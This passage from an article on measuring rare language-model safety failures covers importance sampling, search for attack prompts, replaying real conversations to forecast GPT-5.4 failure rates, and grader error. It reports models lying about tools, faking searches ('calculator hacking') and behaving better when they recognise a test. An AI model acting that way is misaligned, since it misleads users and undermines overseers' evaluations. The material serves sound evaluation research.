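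Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a developer worried about a single token could filter it out. Angell and colleagues extended importance sampling to whole replies. They altered the model's activations to make it more willing to answer harmful questions, sampled replies from this unsafe version, and weighted each harmful reply by how likely the original model was to write it. They could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 with 500 samples, and they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. The method requires access to the model's weights, and they did not test it on multi-turn conversations or on models that reason before answering.

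Each estimate is for a single question, and a small change to the question can change the estimate enormously. Angell and colleagues had another AI model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each question. For one question, they estimated Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer at five in a trillion with the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 with the worst rewording. They checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples, which is too few to confirm a figure as low as five in a trillion. However, the researchers did confirm that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers after fewer samples.

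*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses methods from statistical physics. According to Angell and colleagues, its experiments mostly measure the readability of text from a model trained on simple stories, so they don't yet show how well these methods work for safety failures.

### Searching for failures

Developers also search for rare failures directly. A program can change a prompt step by step to make a bad output more likely, or engineers can train a copy of the model to misbehave and see what it can do. A successful search proves that a failure is possible, but how often the failure occurs depends on how often people would send such a prompt.

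Suppose a search finds a string of ten words that makes a model fail, and each word has a one-in-1,000 chance of appearing in its place. The string would occur by accident once in 10^30 prompts, so it hardly matters as a source of accidental failures. But if somebody published it, thousands of people could deliberately use it the next day, however rarely it had appeared before.

An unsuccessful search is also hard to interpret because, as Jones and colleagues note, a search can get stuck or cover the wrong kind of input. According to Wu and Hilton, any search can become a form of importance sampling if the searcher can calculate how much more likely each prompt was in the search than in real use. People who invent attacks by hand usually can't calculate this.

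OpenAI's published figures show that a collection of known failures poorly reflects how often those failures occur in real use. Its "Challenging Prompts" are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compares GPT-5.4's results on them with its behavior in ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

| Type of failure | Challenging Prompts failed | Failures per 100,000 real replies |
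|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Support for extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

Ranking the risks by the test results would put graphic violence well above sexual content, although sexual content was eight times as common in real use.

### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI propose a more representative test. They take real conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another language model then grades the replies, and the share it flags is the forecast. After release, they grade real conversations with the new model the same way.

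They forecast 20 types of failure for GPT-5.4, including these (all rates are per 100,000 replies):

| Type of failure | Previous model | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Support for extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

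In "calculator hacking", the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast for this behavior was too low by a factor of 21, whereas most forecasts for this model and two earlier ones were within a factor of two to five.

Assuming that each rate would stay the same worked about as well as the replay. The replay was closer for 11 of the 20 types, but its average score was no better. It was more useful where behaviour changed, and was closer for eight of the 11 types whose rate rose or fell by a factor of 1.5 or more. Developers need a forecast most for these types, but they don't know beforehand which ones they are.

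Also, only some of the forecasts were made before GPT-5.4 was released. Williams and colleagues registered a first set on 6 March 2026, then improved the simulation after the release and registered a revised set on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the following day, so they could not have fitted the revised forecasts to the results.

The largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as how tools worked, rather than from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The environment is harder to copy for coding agents because an unreleased model can't safely act on live systems. Williams and colleagues therefore gave another model the original code and past results and had it imitate the tools. When a model was asked to pick the real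 session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Replayed conversations also look less like tests. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 99 to 100% of traditional test sessions as tests, compared with 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test should therefore be less likely to do so in a replay.

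Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can replay WildChat, the public collection that Karne used to set his thresholds. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, even though the conversations dated from 2023 and 2024.

A replay is still subject to the rule of three. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. To be found, a new type of failure has to be more common still, because somebody has to notice it. Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 and found no new type. They assumed that the audit would detect any type that appeared at least ten times, so they could rule out new types with a rate above about 0.003%. A type just below that rate could cause nearly 30,000 failures in a billion replies.

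### When the grader's mistakes outnumber the failures

All these methods need a grader to decide which replies are failures, and for large samples the grader is usually another language model. Suppose it catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless replies. In a million replies with a true failure rate of 0.1%, it flags 900 of the 1,000 failures and 999 harmless replies. The measured rate is 0.19%, almost twice the true rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reports the same result for these error rates.

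The problem is much worse for rarer failures. If only ten of the million replies are failures, only nine of about 1,009 flags are real, as with the ten malicious computer sessions. The measured failure rate is about 0.1%, 100 times the true rate, and it would hardly change if the model stopped failing altogether.

If the grader's error rates are known, one can correct for them. Let m be the measured rate, r the grader's recall and f its false-alarm rate. The standard correction, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language models, is

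true rate = (m − f)/(r − f)

For the 0.1% failure rate, this gives (0.1899% − 0.1%)/(90% − 0.1%) = 0.1%, the true rate. For the rate of ten failures in a million, the correction works only if f is known extremely well. Suppose people check the grader on 100,000 harmless replies and find about 100 false alarms. By the Poisson rule, that count could easily be off by ten. This would shift the corrected estimate by about 110 failures per million, which is 11 times the rate the testers are trying to measure and could make the estimate negative.

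Having people check the 1,009 flagged replies would work better because it removes the false alarms. But reviewers may miss some of the few real failures, as people do when they search images for rare targets.

False alarms could also affect the published results. Suppose the judge that Angell and colleagues used wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000. Among 10,000 harmless replies to a question, it would flag at least one 63% of the time, so most questions would seem to produce a harmful reply. The judge's false-alarm rate must have been much lower than that on Olmo-3-7B's replies, since only 17.9% of questions produced a flag, but it may be higher on models that write differently.

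If the grader in the OpenAI study wrongly flagged 5 in 100,000 harmless replies, those errors could account for all of the observed support for extremism. The same grader scored both the replayed and the real conversations, so its false alarms would appear in both and make the forecast look more accurate than it was.

If a grader misses failures, a clean test result is weaker evidence that failures are rare. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that found only about a fifth of the failure patterns in agents that handle transactions. If a grader catches 20% of individual failures, 3,000 clean tests provide only as much evidence as 600 graded perfectly, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.5% on the failure rate instead of 0.1%. If nobody has checked the grader against human judgements, its recall could be close to zero, so a clean result sets no limit.
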